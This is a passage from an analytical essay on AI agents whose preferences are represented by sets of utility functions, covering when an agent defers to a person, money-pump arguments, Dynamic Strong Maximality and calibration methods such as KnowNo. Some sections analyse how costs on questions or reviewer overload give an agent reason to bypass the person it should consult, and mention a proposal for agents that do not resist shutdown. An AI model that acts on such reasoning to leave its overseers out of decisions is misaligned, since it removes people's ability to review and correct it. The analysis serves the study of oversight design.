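Asking has no cost in the versions of the game described so far. Benavoli and colleagues also analyse a version with one utility in which each message has a cost and deferring requires one extra message. In this version, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. Without the cost, deferring to that person would tie with the best alternative, so any cost makes deferring worse. An uncertain robot defers only if the expected gain from deferring exceeds the cost. In the examples above with normal distributions, a robot facing a cost of 0.1 would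 not ask when the standard deviation is 1 (a gain of 0.08) but would ask when it is 2 (a gain of 0.40).

The same reasoning applies to several utilities. If the status quo is C, the robot proposes B, and it knows that the person will keep C, then deferring yields (5, 8) minus the cost on both utilities. Doing nothing dominates deferring, so a robot that could previously have asked now has a reason to leave the person out of the decision.

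Benavoli and colleagues conclude that someone who values their role as supervisor should not penalise messages. This is good advice about the incentives, but it doesn't make the cost go away. Each question takes up some of the person's time whether or not the robot's payoff includes it, and if the payoff omits it the robot will ask too often. Their formula for the cost has a weakness too. They set it in proportion to the size of the status quo's utility, which has no natural zero. Adding the same constant to every utility changes no preference, yet it can change whether the robot asks. (How to price a question properly is a matter for the later section on setting the width.)

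### People also put decisions off

An agent that defers relies on the person to decide, but experiments suggest that people often prefer to wait too. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) had people choose between lotteries and sure amounts of money, and let them pay a small amount to postpone committing until a later session. People did pay to postpone, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are significantly incomplete. Indifference would not explain the payments, because someone who finds two options equally good loses nothing by picking either and so has no reason to pay for a delay.

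However, a person might also pay to postpone the decision because they expect to know more about their own tastes by the next session, or because they like keeping both options open. The experiment therefore shows incompleteness only if we accept some link between being unable to rank two options and wanting flexibility. This dispute matters less to an agent's designer than to an economist, because the person postpones the decision either way.

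Some people also seem to behave roughly as Bewley's theory predicts. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) reports an experiment with bets whose odds were uncertain, in which about half of the subjects behaved consistently with a generalisation of his model. Distorted probabilities, mistakes and intransitive indifference could not explain the pattern, and it persisted when the experimenters varied the prize. However, a laboratory bet is very different from a request that interrupts someone's work.

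Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered a design that comes closer to measuring width. They present a series of choice lists and let people defer some of the choices. The deferred choices show where a person is unsure, so the experimenters can record a range of utilities instead of a single number. This range resembles the band of unranked sure amounts that Karni and Vierø use to measure incompleteness. The design also compares choices framed as gains with choices framed as losses. If the range differs between the two, part of the measured width comes from the framing rather than the person's values.

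Costa-Gomes and co-workers found that people chose more consistently when they could defer. If this carries over to an agent's requests, a request that demands a yes or no will get a less reliable answer than one that also accepts "not now" or "either". But if the person postpones the decision, the default stays in effect until they decide. An agent under the unanimity rule and a person who dislikes deciding can keep a dominated default in place indefinitely, even though each would accept a decision by the other.

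### Too many requests

Both game models hold the person's error rate fixed, however often the robot asks. But a person who receives hundreds of requests will probably read each one less carefully. Suppose the robot's belief about U is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, as before, and the reviewer judges U with a normally distributed error. Acting without asking is worth 1, and asking is worth the following amounts.

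| Standard deviation of the reviewer's error | Value of asking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.83 |

Asking stops being worthwhile once the reviewer's error rises to just below the robot's own uncertainty. So a tired reviewer does harm both by blocking good actions and by letting bad ones through.

Another likely response to overload is to approve requests without reading them. Suppose a reviewer can check 20 requests a day properly and approves the rest unread. The agent has 20 doubtful actions, each with a mean utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and 180 routine ones with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If it asks only about the doubtful ones, the reviewer checks them all and adds about 7.9 units of utility. If it asks about all 200 and the reviewer can't tell them apart, an average of 2 doubtful and 18 routine actions get a proper check,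 which adds only about 0.9. The extra questions remove almost nine tenths of the benefit of oversight, even though each would have been worth asking on its own, since even a routine action has a small chance of being harmful. The numbers are invented, but the same thing will happen whenever attention is limited and routine requests take it away from doubtful ones.

Unread approvals can also mislead the agent about the person's values. In the off-switch game, the robot treats the person's response as evidence. If it believes the reviewer is rational, it infers from an approval that U is positive, and its estimate of U rises from 1 to 1.29. If the reviewer approved without looking, the increase is unjustified. An agent that correctly recognises the careless reviewer avoids this mistake, but asking is then worth no more to it than acting, so it stops asking if each message carries any penalty.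 Excessive requests can therefore give a well-informed agent a good reason to bypass the person it should consult.

The number of requests also depends on how the agent chooses its proposals. Benavoli and colleagues compare a robot that proposes the act with the greatest expected improvement with one that proposes whatever the person is most likely to accept. They call the second strategy "corporate" and remark that companies that charge for use profit from frequent interaction. Suppose the status quo is E and both sides know that w is 0.6. The first robot proposes B at once. The second may propose any option that beats the status quo, so it could move the person from E (4.0) to A (6.0), then to C (6.2), then to B (6.8), making three requests instead of one. This happens only with a perfectly rational person, who accepts every improvement, however small. If the person sometimes errs, they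 are more likely to approve bigger improvements, so the second robot also proposes B at once.

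## What happens over a sequence of choices

The robot that moved its owner from E to A, then to C and then to B at least improved matters with every step. An agent that follows maximality may instead swap one option for another that it can't rank against the first, and a series of such swaps can leave the person worse off under every utility in the set.

Suppose w is in [0.4, 0.6] and there is another option, B⁻ (7.8, 4.8), which is B with 0.2 taken off both scores, so it is 0.2 worse than B at every w. B⁻ and C are incomparable, because C leads 6.8 to 6.0 at w = 0.4 and B⁻ leads 6.6 to 6.2 at w = 0.6. An agent that holds B may trade it for C, because B does not dominate C. It may then trade C for B⁻, because C does not dominate B⁻. Neither trade breaks the agent's rules, but together they leave it with B⁻ instead of B.

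Decision theorists call a sequence of offers like this a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls an option a "souring" of another if it is the same except for being certainly worse in some respect, and a "sweetening" if it is certainly better. The sequence from B to C to B⁻ is a *single-souring money pump*. The agent can lose but isn't forced to, and if it tosses a fair coin at each offer, it ends up with B⁻ only a quarter of the time. But the offers can continue, starting with C⁻ (4.8, 7.8) in exchange for B⁻, and the agent loses another 0.2 with each full round. After fifteen rounds it would hold (5, 2), which is worse than E at every w in the range.

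An agent with a single utility function avoids this. If w is known to be 0.5, the agent may swap B for C because they tie, but it will refuse B⁻, which is worth 0.2 less.

### The veto rule

A cautious designer could use a *veto rule*, under which the agent refuses an offer if any utility in the set ranks it below what the agent already has. Like an agent under Bewley's inertia rule with B as its default, it keeps B when someone offers C, so it never ends up with B⁻. Each trade it accepts leaves it at least as well off under every utility, so the whole sequence does too.

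The caution that keeps the agent safe also makes it miss gains. In the *single-sweetening money pump*, B⁺ (8.1, 5.1) replaces B⁻, so the agent can swap B for C and then C for B⁺. B⁺ is better than B under every utility, but the agent can reach it only through C, which it vetoes, so it keeps B. It would turn down the first swap however large the missed gain, even if the second offer were worth ten times as much as B.

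Judging each offer separately causes both over-permissiveness and paralysis. An agent that accepts any undominated offer can lose what it had, and one that rejects any offer that scores lower on even one of its utility functions can miss a certain improvement.

### The case for committing in advance

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that an agent in this position gains by making its preferences more complete. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy below both and David ranks it above both. John therefore vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni, and they can get stuck with mushroom. If each gives up that veto, they can get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, and both can expect to do better.

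B, C and B⁺ have the same structure as mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni. Suppose chance gives the agent either B or C, with equal probability. If it has B, someone offers it C, and if it has C, someone offers it B⁺. Under the veto rule, it refuses either offer and ends up with B half the time and C half the time. If it has committed to accept whichever offer it gets, it ends up with C half the time and B⁺ half the time. The commitment raises its expected utility from 6.5 to 6.55, whatever w is.

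The commitment may have to be random. If C is offered only half the time, an agent that always accepts will give up C more often than it gains it. At w = 0.4, its expected utility falls from 6.5 to 6.4. It can correct this by accepting B⁺ only half the time. The chance of ending with C then stays at one half, a probability of one quarter moves from B to B⁺, and expected utility is 6.525 at every w. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable whenever some option is incomparable both with another option and with an improved version of that other option. They present the argument as informal, and it assumes the same probabilities of future offers for every utility function.

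Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) had already pointed out that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions about how agents choose. Commenting on Wentworth and Lorell's post, Thornley replied that their argument assumes the veto rule. An agent could instead compare whole sequences of trades, reject any sequence if another available one is at least as good under every utility and better under at least one, and pick freely among the rest. Thornley calls this the Caprice Rule. In the sweetening sequence, such an agent swaps B for C without any prior commitment, because keeping B is worse than going on to B⁺. If the agent can't foresee the offer of B⁺, it will miss the gain, but it won't notice a reason to change its preferences.

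Wentworth answers that agents rarely know which trades will come. Thornley responds by assigning probabilities to those trades. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will offer it B⁺ after it swaps B for C, and it expects to accept. Taking C is then worth 6.55 at every w, while keeping B is worth between 6.2 and 6.8, depending on w. Neither option dominates the other, so the agent may choose either.

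Thornley seems right that incomplete preferences don't condemn an agent to dominated sequences. But looking ahead restricts the agent more than his reply suggests. Go back to the case where chance gives the agent B or C, and value its four possible plans before it knows which it will get:

| Plan | Expected utility for w from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 6.5 throughout |
| Accept both offers | 6.55 throughout |
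| Accept C, refuse B⁺ | 6.8 to 6.2 |
| Refuse C, accept B⁺ | 6.25 to 6.85 |

The second plan dominates the first, and the other three are undominated. The agent has to abandon its policy of keeping whatever it has, but it doesn't have to settle on one utility function. Looking ahead has the same effect here as Wentworth and Lorell's contract.

Their argument still partly applies to designers. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer or training process might do better by completing a short-sighted agent's preferences, but only if some sequences are more likely than others. If B leads to C⁺ as often as C leads to B⁺, a short-sighted agent ends up with a dominated result half the time, whether it favours B or C.

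### Strong Maximality and its dynamic version

A more formal answer starts from a rule for single menus. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, calls it *Strong Maximality*:

1. Eliminate every option if the agent strictly prefers another option on the menu.
2. Eliminate any remaining option that the agent finds exactly as good as an eliminated one.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing more drops out.

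In Bradley's example, a teacher knows three students' marks only as ranges, and treats overlapping ranges as equal. Ann has 80–90 in maths and 60–70 in English, Bob has 56–65 and 66–75, and Carol has 75–85 and 55–65. Ann is clearly better than Bob at maths and not clearly worse at English, so the teacher ranks her higher. Bob and Carol are each clearly better at one subject, so the teacher ranks them equally. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. Ordinary maximality permits Ann and Carol, because the teacher ranks nobody above either of them. Strong Maximality eliminates Bob first, and then Carol because she ranks equally with Bob.

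This can't happen with a utility set. If two options tie under every utility, anything that dominates one also dominates the other, so step 2 never removes anything new. Bradley proves more generally that the two rules agree whenever preferences are transitive. He also proves that Strong Maximality always leaves at least one option on a finite menu exactly when preferences are *Suzumura consistent*, meaning that if a chain of comparisons makes x at least as good as y, the agent never strictly prefers y to x. Preferences from a utility set are always Suzumura consistent.

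Strong Maximality alone doesn't stop the agent from trading B for C and C for B⁻. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, therefore applies it to plans and gives the agent a memory. Under *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, or DSM, the agent may follow a plan only if

(a) the plan is strongly maximal among those still open, and

(b) no other plan that passes (a) was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

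In the souring sequence, the agent starts with three plans, which end in B, C and B⁻. B dominates B⁻, so the agent may aim for B or C. Suppose it aims for C and makes the first swap. It then has to choose between keeping C and accepting B⁻. Both pass (a), because they are incomparable and B is no longer available. But C was permissible at the start and B⁻ was not, so B⁻ fails (b), and the agent keeps C.

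In the sweetening sequence, the plans end in B, C and B⁺. B⁺ dominates B, so the agent must first swap B for C. It may then keep C or swap it for B⁺, since both were permissible from the start.

| Rule | Possible results if C leads to B⁻ | Possible results if C leads to B⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any undominated offer | B, C or B⁻ | B, C or B⁺ |
| Veto rule | B | B |
| DSM | B or C | C or B⁺ |

Only DSM avoids a dominated result in both columns.

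### What Petersen proves

Petersen proves that this holds for decision trees in general, and considers three kinds of planner. A *naive* agent starts on an acceptable plan and may pick a new one at each later step. If it knows the whole tree and follows DSM, it can reach every outcome that was strongly maximal at the start, and no others. This also holds with chance events, provided their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them. For this agent, Strong Maximality is not enough but DSM is, even without the restriction on probabilities. A *resolute* agent picks a plan once and sticks to it, so the result follows immediately.

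The proofs assume Suzumura-consistent preferences that don't change as the agent moves through the tree. Under uncertainty, they also assume that the agent has precise probabilities and values a plan by averaging over its possible results. The guarantee is relative to what the agent knows. If the agent is wrong about which offers will follow, it can still end up with less than it could have had, but so can an agent with a single utility function.

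Some philosophers would object to this use of memory, because they think only the options still available should affect a choice. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* calls this principle "Decision-Tree Separability", and Gustafsson accepts it. He would say that once the agent holds C, the fact that it could have kept B is a sunk cost and gives it no reason to refuse B⁻. He thinks the mistake was the first swap, when the agent gave up B without being able to rule out that it would later take B⁻.

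This is a serious objection if the question is what rationality requires of a person. But a designer can build an agent that remembers what it turned down, and in the example that agent does better by every one of its utility functions. Gustafsson's point still matters for an agent that can't rely on its memory or its later choices. Such an agent should keep B, which brings back some of the inaction DSM was meant to prevent.

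### Trammelling

If an agent must avoid dominated sequences, its earlier choices may restrict its later ones until it behaves as if it had a single utility function. Petersen calls this worry *trammelling*.

Suppose the agent faces eight decisions whose scores add up. Each offers a trade that gains one point on the first value and gives up points on the second, with 0.7 points given up in the first decision, 0.8 in the next, and so on up to 1.4. With w in [0.4, 0.6], a trade is certainly worth accepting only if it gives up less than about 0.67 points, and certainly worth refusing only if it gives up more than 1.5. Each decision is therefore open when considered alone, so there are 256 possible patterns of accepting and refusing. But a pattern that gives up 1.2 points in one decision and refuses to give up 0.9 in another is dominated, because swapping those two choices would gain the same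 point and give up less. Only nine patterns are undominated, and in each the agent accepts every trade up to some size and refuses every larger one. Each of the nine matches the choices of an agent with some fixed w.

Petersen and Eric Chen nevertheless argue that trammelling does not occur when the agent knows the tree. They use Bradley's distinction between choices that preferences permit, choices that they require, and choices that the agent actually makes. All nine patterns are permissible at the start and none is required. The agent will follow one of them, but an observer who inferred its w from that pattern might wrongly predict what it would do the next time it faced the same eight decisions.

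In the discussion beneath Petersen's post, Wentworth objects that this merely moves the trammelling to the beginning. The agent picks a plan and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete. He and Petersen agree on the behaviour and disagree on whether it matters, and the answer depends on what the gaps are for. The dispute arose from a proposal by Thornley for AI systems that don't resist being shut down, which relies on the agent having no preference between certain outcomes. Wentworth wants an agent that will never work to get from one side of such a gap to the other. DSM alone doesn't provide that, since in the sweetening sequence it requires the agent to swap B for C. (Petersen replies that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions.)

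The restriction looks harmless, and even desirable, for an agent that serves a person whose values are open. The 247 excluded patterns all waste points that the person cares about, and the nine that remain cover the whole range of w.

Unforeseen offers are harder to handle. Petersen extends DSM so that the agent won't accept something worse than an option it knowingly passed up. If new offers lead only to outcomes the agent already knew about, it can choose among the acceptable ones as freely as before. If they bring new outcomes, it may no longer be free to choose between two incomparable options. Petersen proves a limit on this loss of freedom for cases where the options divide into classes, so that two options are comparable exactly when they belong to the same class. The agent can then always choose freely among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. Utility sets seldom divide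 options this way. The limit doesn't apply to the five-option example, because E is comparable with both B and C, which dominate it, but B and C are incomparable with each other.

### Past choices are not evidence

When an agent rules out an option because of its own history, that option is no longer admissible, but this should not count as a narrowing of the utility set. Suppose one agent gave up B for C on a coin toss and now refuses B⁻. Another agent with the same utility set started with C and was never offered B, so it may accept B⁻. Both have the same information about the person's values, so the difference between them belongs in a separate record of what each has turned down.

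Mixing the two records leads to mistakes. Choosing C over B fits only a w of 0.5 or less, so an agent that learned from its own coin toss would shrink its range to [0.4, 0.5]. If it then had to choose between A and D, it would find D at least as good throughout the range and take it without asking. But if w is really 0.6, A is worth 6 and D is worth 4. With the original range, A and D are incomparable, so the agent would have asked under the unanimity rule. Forced choices can produce the same false precision, but here the agent generated the misleading data itself.

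Keeping the records apart also lets new evidence override old choices. Suppose the agent holds C, is offered B⁻, and learns from the person that w is 0.6. It should accept, because B⁻ is worth 6.6 and C only 6.2, even though it once gave up B, which is worth 6.8. A simpler policy from Thornley's post, never to choose anything worse than an option already turned down, would forbid both B⁻ and C if the agent applied it literally to its new utility. DSM gives the right answer here because C fails (a), which leaves nothing for (b) to compare. Petersen's theorems don't guarantee that it always will, because they assume fixed preferences and a learning agent's preferences change.

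In the eight-decision example, an agent that refuses to pay 0.9 should keep refusing higher prices unless it learns something new. If the person then reveals that w is 0.6, the agent should accept every remaining offer, since all the prices are below 1.5. If it had treated its own refusal as evidence about w, it would have ruled out values above about 0.47, including the true one.

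## Ways to set the width: confidence, stakes and the cost of asking

The earlier examples assumed a range for w. A designer has to derive it from evidence, and evidence about a person's values rarely gives a sharp boundary between possible and impossible weights. Suppose an agent has watched someone's choices and estimates w at 0.6, with a standard error of 0.05. If the error is normally distributed, the agent can calculate a range for any confidence level.

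| Confidence | Range of w | Maximal options |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | [0.566, 0.634] | B |
| 80% | [0.536, 0.664] | B |
| 95% | [0.502, 0.698] | B |
| 99% | [0.471, 0.729] | A, B, C |

All four ranges are based on the same evidence, and they are *nested*, meaning each lies inside the next. A and C become candidates again at 99% because that range includes weights above 5/7 and below 1/2. Under the unanimity rule, the agent takes B at 95% confidence and asks at 99%. Whether the agent asks the person therefore depends on the confidence level, which can't be determined from the evidence about w.

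### The berry problem

One response is to keep the whole family of sets and pick one for each decision. Loui, Feldman and Kyburg propose this for an agent with uncertain probabilities in *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013, but dating from the 1980s). In their example, the agent finds a berry and has to decide whether to eat it. Eating a good berry is worth 10 and eating a bad one is worth −30. Leaving the berry is worth −10 if the agent later goes hungry and 0 if it doesn't. All four berries it ate before were good, and it went hungry on 3 of 14 earlier trips.

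If the berry is good with probability p and the agent goes hungry with probability h, eating is worth 40p − 30 and not eating is worth −10h. Loui and colleagues count one act as better than another only if its lowest possible value is above the other's highest. At 0.99 confidence, they put p in [0.35, 1] and h in [0, 0.55], and neither act is better. At 0.75 confidence, they put p in [0.75, 1] and h in [0.15, 0.3], and eating is better.

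The printed figures contain two errors. The lowest value of eating at 0.99 confidence is printed as −16.8, but 40 × 0.35 − 30 is −16, which doesn't change the result. The second error, in the 0.35 itself, matters more. Loui and colleagues say they use Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method for estimating a probability from a count. With four good berries out of four, the one-sided lower bound is the p that solves p⁴ = 1 − confidence, which is 0.32 at 0.99 confidence and 0.71 at 0.75.

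| Intervals | Confidence | Value of eating | Value of not eating | Surviving acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed, first slip corrected | 0.99 | −16 to 10 | −5.5 to 0 | both |
| As printed | 0.75 | 0 to 10 | −3 to −1.5 | eating |
| Recomputed | 0.99 | −17.4 to 10 | −5.6 to −0.3 | both |
| Recomputed | 0.75 | −1.7 to 10 | −3.4 to −1.2 | both |
| Recomputed | 0.70 | −0.4 to 10 | −3.2 to −1.4 | eating |

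The recomputed bounds favor eating only when confidence drops to about 0.73, or to about 0.47 with the more usual two-sided intervals. The example still shows that lowering the confidence level can settle a decision, but four berries are weaker evidence for eating than the printed numbers suggest.

Comparing whole intervals is harmless here because p affects only one act and h only the other. When one unknown affects every option, the method can fail to rule out a worse option. With the weight w in [0.3, 0.7], A is worth between 3 and 7 and B between 5.9 and 7.1. The intervals overlap, so the comparison doesn't rule out A, even though B is better at every weight in the range. An agent that compares whole intervals therefore has to narrow its set further than necessary before it can act.

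### When to stop narrowing

Loui and colleagues' agent starts with the set that carries the least risk of error and works through the sequence. It stops when only one act remains, or when the set has shrunk to a single probability distribution and it can choose by ordinary expected utility. It also stops when the next set would carry more risk of error than is acceptable for the decision. In that case it makes no choice, and may collect more data or suspend judgement. The acceptable risk depends on the payoffs. For a lottery that pays 20 to 1, Loui and colleagues see no point in using a set with an error of 0.05 or more.

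One objection is that this rule picks whichever width yields a decision, much as a careless scientist might relax a significance test until the result passes. Loui and colleagues reply that no width is preferable in advance. The interval [0, 1] can never be wrong, and people use narrower ones only because [0, 1] is too uninformative, so they have already given up some certainty for usefulness. If 0.94 and 0.96 are both acceptable levels of confidence and only one of them yields a decision, Loui and colleagues see no reason to insist on the other.

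This seems right as long as the agent fixed the acceptable levels beforehand. But with nested sets, the search has no effect on what the agent chooses. If only B survives in some wide set, monotonicity implies that only B survives in every narrower one, so the agent could have gone straight to the narrowest set it tolerates and made the same choice. Loui and colleagues acknowledge that, for nested sets, their agent decides exactly like one that keeps only the most specific set. The choice therefore depends on the limit on error. If the true weight is 0.49, which makes C slightly better than B, and the standard error is 0.05, an agent that may narrow its range to the 50% level will wrongly rule out C about 19% of the time. With a limit at the 95% level, it will do so about 1.5% of the time. With no limit, it ends up acting on its single best guess, like an ordinary utility maximiser.

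The search does affect choices when the sets aren't nested, which can happen if a less cautious set takes more facts for granted. In another version of the berry problem, the agent has just eaten, so it won't go hungry, and the berry looks good. With p in [0.6, 0.8], eating is worth between −6 and 2, so the agent can't decide. It then accepts a less certain fact, that the light is misleading. This puts p in [0.3, 0.4], where eating is worth at most −14, so the agent leaves the berry. But if someone offers an even bet that the berry is good, the bet is already favourable under the first set, so the agent takes it without considering the light. Loui and colleagues accept this, since the agent would give consistent odds if it faced both decisions together. The result is still uncomfortable, because the agent has just relied on the misleading light to refuse the berry.

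### Higher stakes, wider sets

The economist Brian Hill proposes setting the width by the importance of the decision. In *Confidence in preferences* (2012), he represents a person's preferences by a nested family of sets of rankings. The more confident the person is that x is better than y, the larger the sets in which every ranking puts x above y. Hill's cautiousness coefficient assigns one of these sets to each level of importance, with larger sets for more important decisions. The person then applies the unanimity rule to the assigned set.

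An agent might use the 80% range of w to book a restaurant and the 99% range to choose a flat. If both decisions had the scores of the five-option menu, it would book B at once and ask about the flat. Hill gives the example of a secretary who makes many decisions for her boss but won't make certain others without him. If the agent can't defer, it uses the highest confidence level at which some option passes. In the example at the start of this section, it would choose B at just over 95%.

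Separating the family of sets from the rule that selects one lets a designer change how often an agent asks without changing its estimate of the person's values. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, develops the theory for uncertain probabilities and proves that two people who are equally confident in all their preferences can differ in decisiveness only if their cautiousness coefficients differ. So if the agent asks too often, the designer can lower the confidence required for minor decisions.

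The theory is hard to apply when the agent has to measure the stakes itself. In the later paper, Hill derives the stakes from a utility function and assumes that the person is fully confident in it, so only the probabilities are in doubt. An agent with a utility set has no such function. It could measure the stakes of a choice by the largest gap between the options under any utility in its set, but then the width depends on the stakes and the stakes depend on the width. Suppose the rule is to use [0.4, 0.6] for stakes of up to 3 and [0.25, 0.75] for anything higher, and the agent must choose between A and D. The largest gap is 2 under the narrow range and 5 under the wide one, so both ranges satisfy the rule and the agent still can't tell which to use.

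The agent can avoid this circularity by always measuring the stakes with its widest set, but the result then depends on how the designer scaled the utility functions. Minimum regret has the same weakness. Hill (2012) takes the importance of a decision as given from outside, which seems better for this kind of agent. A designer can use the amount of money involved, the number of people affected or how hard the action is to reverse. These measures are rough, and deciding how much each should count is a value judgement, but the agent can use them without first knowing w.

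Another worry is that choices at different stakes may together violate standard axioms of rational choice. Hill describes someone who has seen fifteen draws from an urn, nine of them black, and who can take a bet that is worthwhile if the chance of black is above 0.4. If the chance were exactly 0.4, nine or more black balls would turn up about 9.5% of the time, so the evidence passes a significance test at the 10% level. Hill thinks it is reasonable to accept a small bet on this evidence but have no settled preference about the same bet at 100,000 times the stakes. The standard independence axiom forbids this. Transitivity fails in a similar way, because someone may welcome one more $10 bet whatever they already hold and still be undecided about a thousand of them at once.

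These failures are fairly mild. Hill calls them abstentions from transitivity, because preferences disappear as the stakes rise but never reverse. Preferences also can't form a cycle, because the sets are nested. If the agent strictly preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, each at its own level of stakes, all three preferences would hold under every utility function in the smallest of the three sets, and no utility function can rank options in a cycle.

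An agent that acts step by step still faces a practical version of the problem. For the agent with an estimate of 0.6 and a standard error of 0.05, moving from C to B is important enough to require the 99% range. That range leaves the two options incomparable, so the agent asks. But the same move can be split into a hundred steps, each of which gains 0.03 on the first value and loses 0.03 on the second. If each step counts as minor, the agent uses the 80% range, where every weight is above 0.5, so it accepts every step and reaches B without asking. A stakes rule therefore needs to apply to the whole plan, so the agent must recognise that the steps belong to one plan.

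### Ignoring utilities that barely separate the options

Sometimes the agent knows how a person ranks certain options but not how strongly they feel about them. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, start with all the utility functions that fit the known rankings and any known comparisons of strength, such as that the person would gain more by exchanging b for a than d for c. They scale every function to run from 0 to 1. They then choose a number δ, the *granularity*, and keep only the functions that place each option at least δ above every option the person ranks strictly lower. They apply the same threshold to the comparisons of strength.

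Raising the threshold δ narrows the set. If the agent knows only that someone ranks five options in a strict order, δ = 0.1 leaves infinitely many utility functions. At δ = 0.25 only one is left, with the options evenly spaced at 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, because four gaps of at least 0.25 use up the whole scale. Any higher δ leaves none. Raising δ can therefore take the agent from not knowing how strong the person's preferences are to having a single exact utility function, without any new answers from the person.

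Jansen and colleagues compare δ to the "just noticeable difference" in psychology. If people can't notice a difference in utility smaller than δ, then someone who ranked B above A must have noticed a difference of at least δ. This reasoning is sound if the designer has measured the threshold. But measuring it is difficult, so they also suggest raising δ until the decision rule can separate two acts, then asking the person whether differences below that level can be ignored. If the person says no, the agent makes no decision.

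This resembles Loui and colleagues' search, and in the five-option example it can go wrong. For simplicity, leave the utilities on their scale of 0 to 10. The agent knows that w is at least 0.4 and that the person prefers B to A, so w is below 5/7. B and C are both maximal. B's lead over A is 5 − 7w, and requiring a lead of at least δ means that

w ≤ (5 − δ)/7.

At δ = 1.5, this limits w to [0.4, 0.5]. C is then at least as good as every other option throughout the range, so the agent can take it under the unanimity rule. The only preference the person expressed was for B, but the agent assumed that this preference was strong and so treated it as a reason to choose C. Somebody who agrees that differences of 1.5 are too small to matter probably doesn't realise that they have agreed to this.

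### Calibration by coverage

A 95% range for w will contain the true weight 95% of the time only if the agent's model of its own errors is right. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that corrects the width using past cases in which the truth later became known. The designer scores each past case by how badly the prediction missed, and the method sorts the N scores from smallest to largest. To cover a new case with probability 1 − ε, it takes the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as a cutoff. The new prediction set includes everything that would score no higher than the cutoff.

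With 19 past cases and ε = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places among them, so it has at least an 18/20 chance of being at or below the threshold. This holds regardless of how good the prediction model is.

For a utility set, the past cases could be people whose weights the agent first estimated and later learned well. Each person's score is the size of the error in the first estimate divided by its standard error. If the errors were normally distributed, 90% of the scores would be below 1.64. With an estimate of 0.6 and a standard error of 0.05, the range would then be [0.518, 0.682], which permits only B. If the past scores show that the agent needs 2.5 standard errors to cover 90% of people, the range widens to [0.475, 0.725], which permits A and C again. For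 people whose values leave several weights open, the designer should measure the error from the estimate to the far end of the person's own range, so that the agent's set covers the whole target set.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) applied conformal prediction to candidate actions instead of utilities. In its system, KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps for a robot, and a fifth answer is added, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each answer a probability, and KnowNo keeps the answers above a calibrated threshold. If only one answer is left, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

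Ren and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 400 labelled examples. Labelling took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. They compared KnowNo with a robot that never asks and with "Simple Set", which adds answers, most probable first, until their total probability passes a fixed level. In one test on real robots, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. In the other, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The researchers tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans so that they could compare the number of questions under each method.

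| Test | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Average set size | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps |
| Sorting | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps |
| Sorting | Never asks | 41% | 38% | – | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |

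KnowNo reached the target for correct plans in both tests and asked less often than Simple Set, but it still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its plans, and in the kitchen the robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly. The guarantee doesn't depend on the language model, but the help rates are weak evidence about current systems because the experiments used models from 2023 that are now long out of date.

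The drawback of that independence is that coverage doesn't limit the size of the set. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which favoured later answers on the list regardless of their content, KnowNo still met its target for correct plans, but only by keeping 2.5 answers on average and asking for help 86% of the time. A model that couldn't identify the right action could also meet the target if the robot asked almost every time. Coverage therefore protects against confident error but not against paralysis, which the designer has to address separately.

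The guarantee doesn't apply to each case separately either. An agent can reach 85% overall by covering 99% of the easy two thirds of cases and only 57% of the rest. The robot may therefore be right less than 85% of the time when it acts without asking. In the kitchen test, KnowNo acted without asking in 33% of tasks, and 13% of all its plans were wrong. If all the wrong plans had been in those tasks, it would have been wrong in about two fifths of them. Ren and colleagues don't report how the errors were divided. The guarantee also requires that new cases resemble the calibration examples and that the person answers correctly.

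For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each past example by its worst step, so that the guarantee covers the whole sequence. Without this, if five independent steps each had 85% coverage, all five would be covered only 44% of the time.

Their treatment of several acceptable actions is less suitable for a person whose values are open. If somebody asks for a soda and either Coke or Sprite would do, the set only has to contain one. A robot that keeps only Coke satisfies the guarantee but makes the person's choice for them. A set of actions also has to be recalculated for every new menu of options, and it doesn't show how much the person would lose from a mistake. An agent with a calibrated utility set could reuse it on a new menu and calculate the possible loss.

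### Calibration by cost

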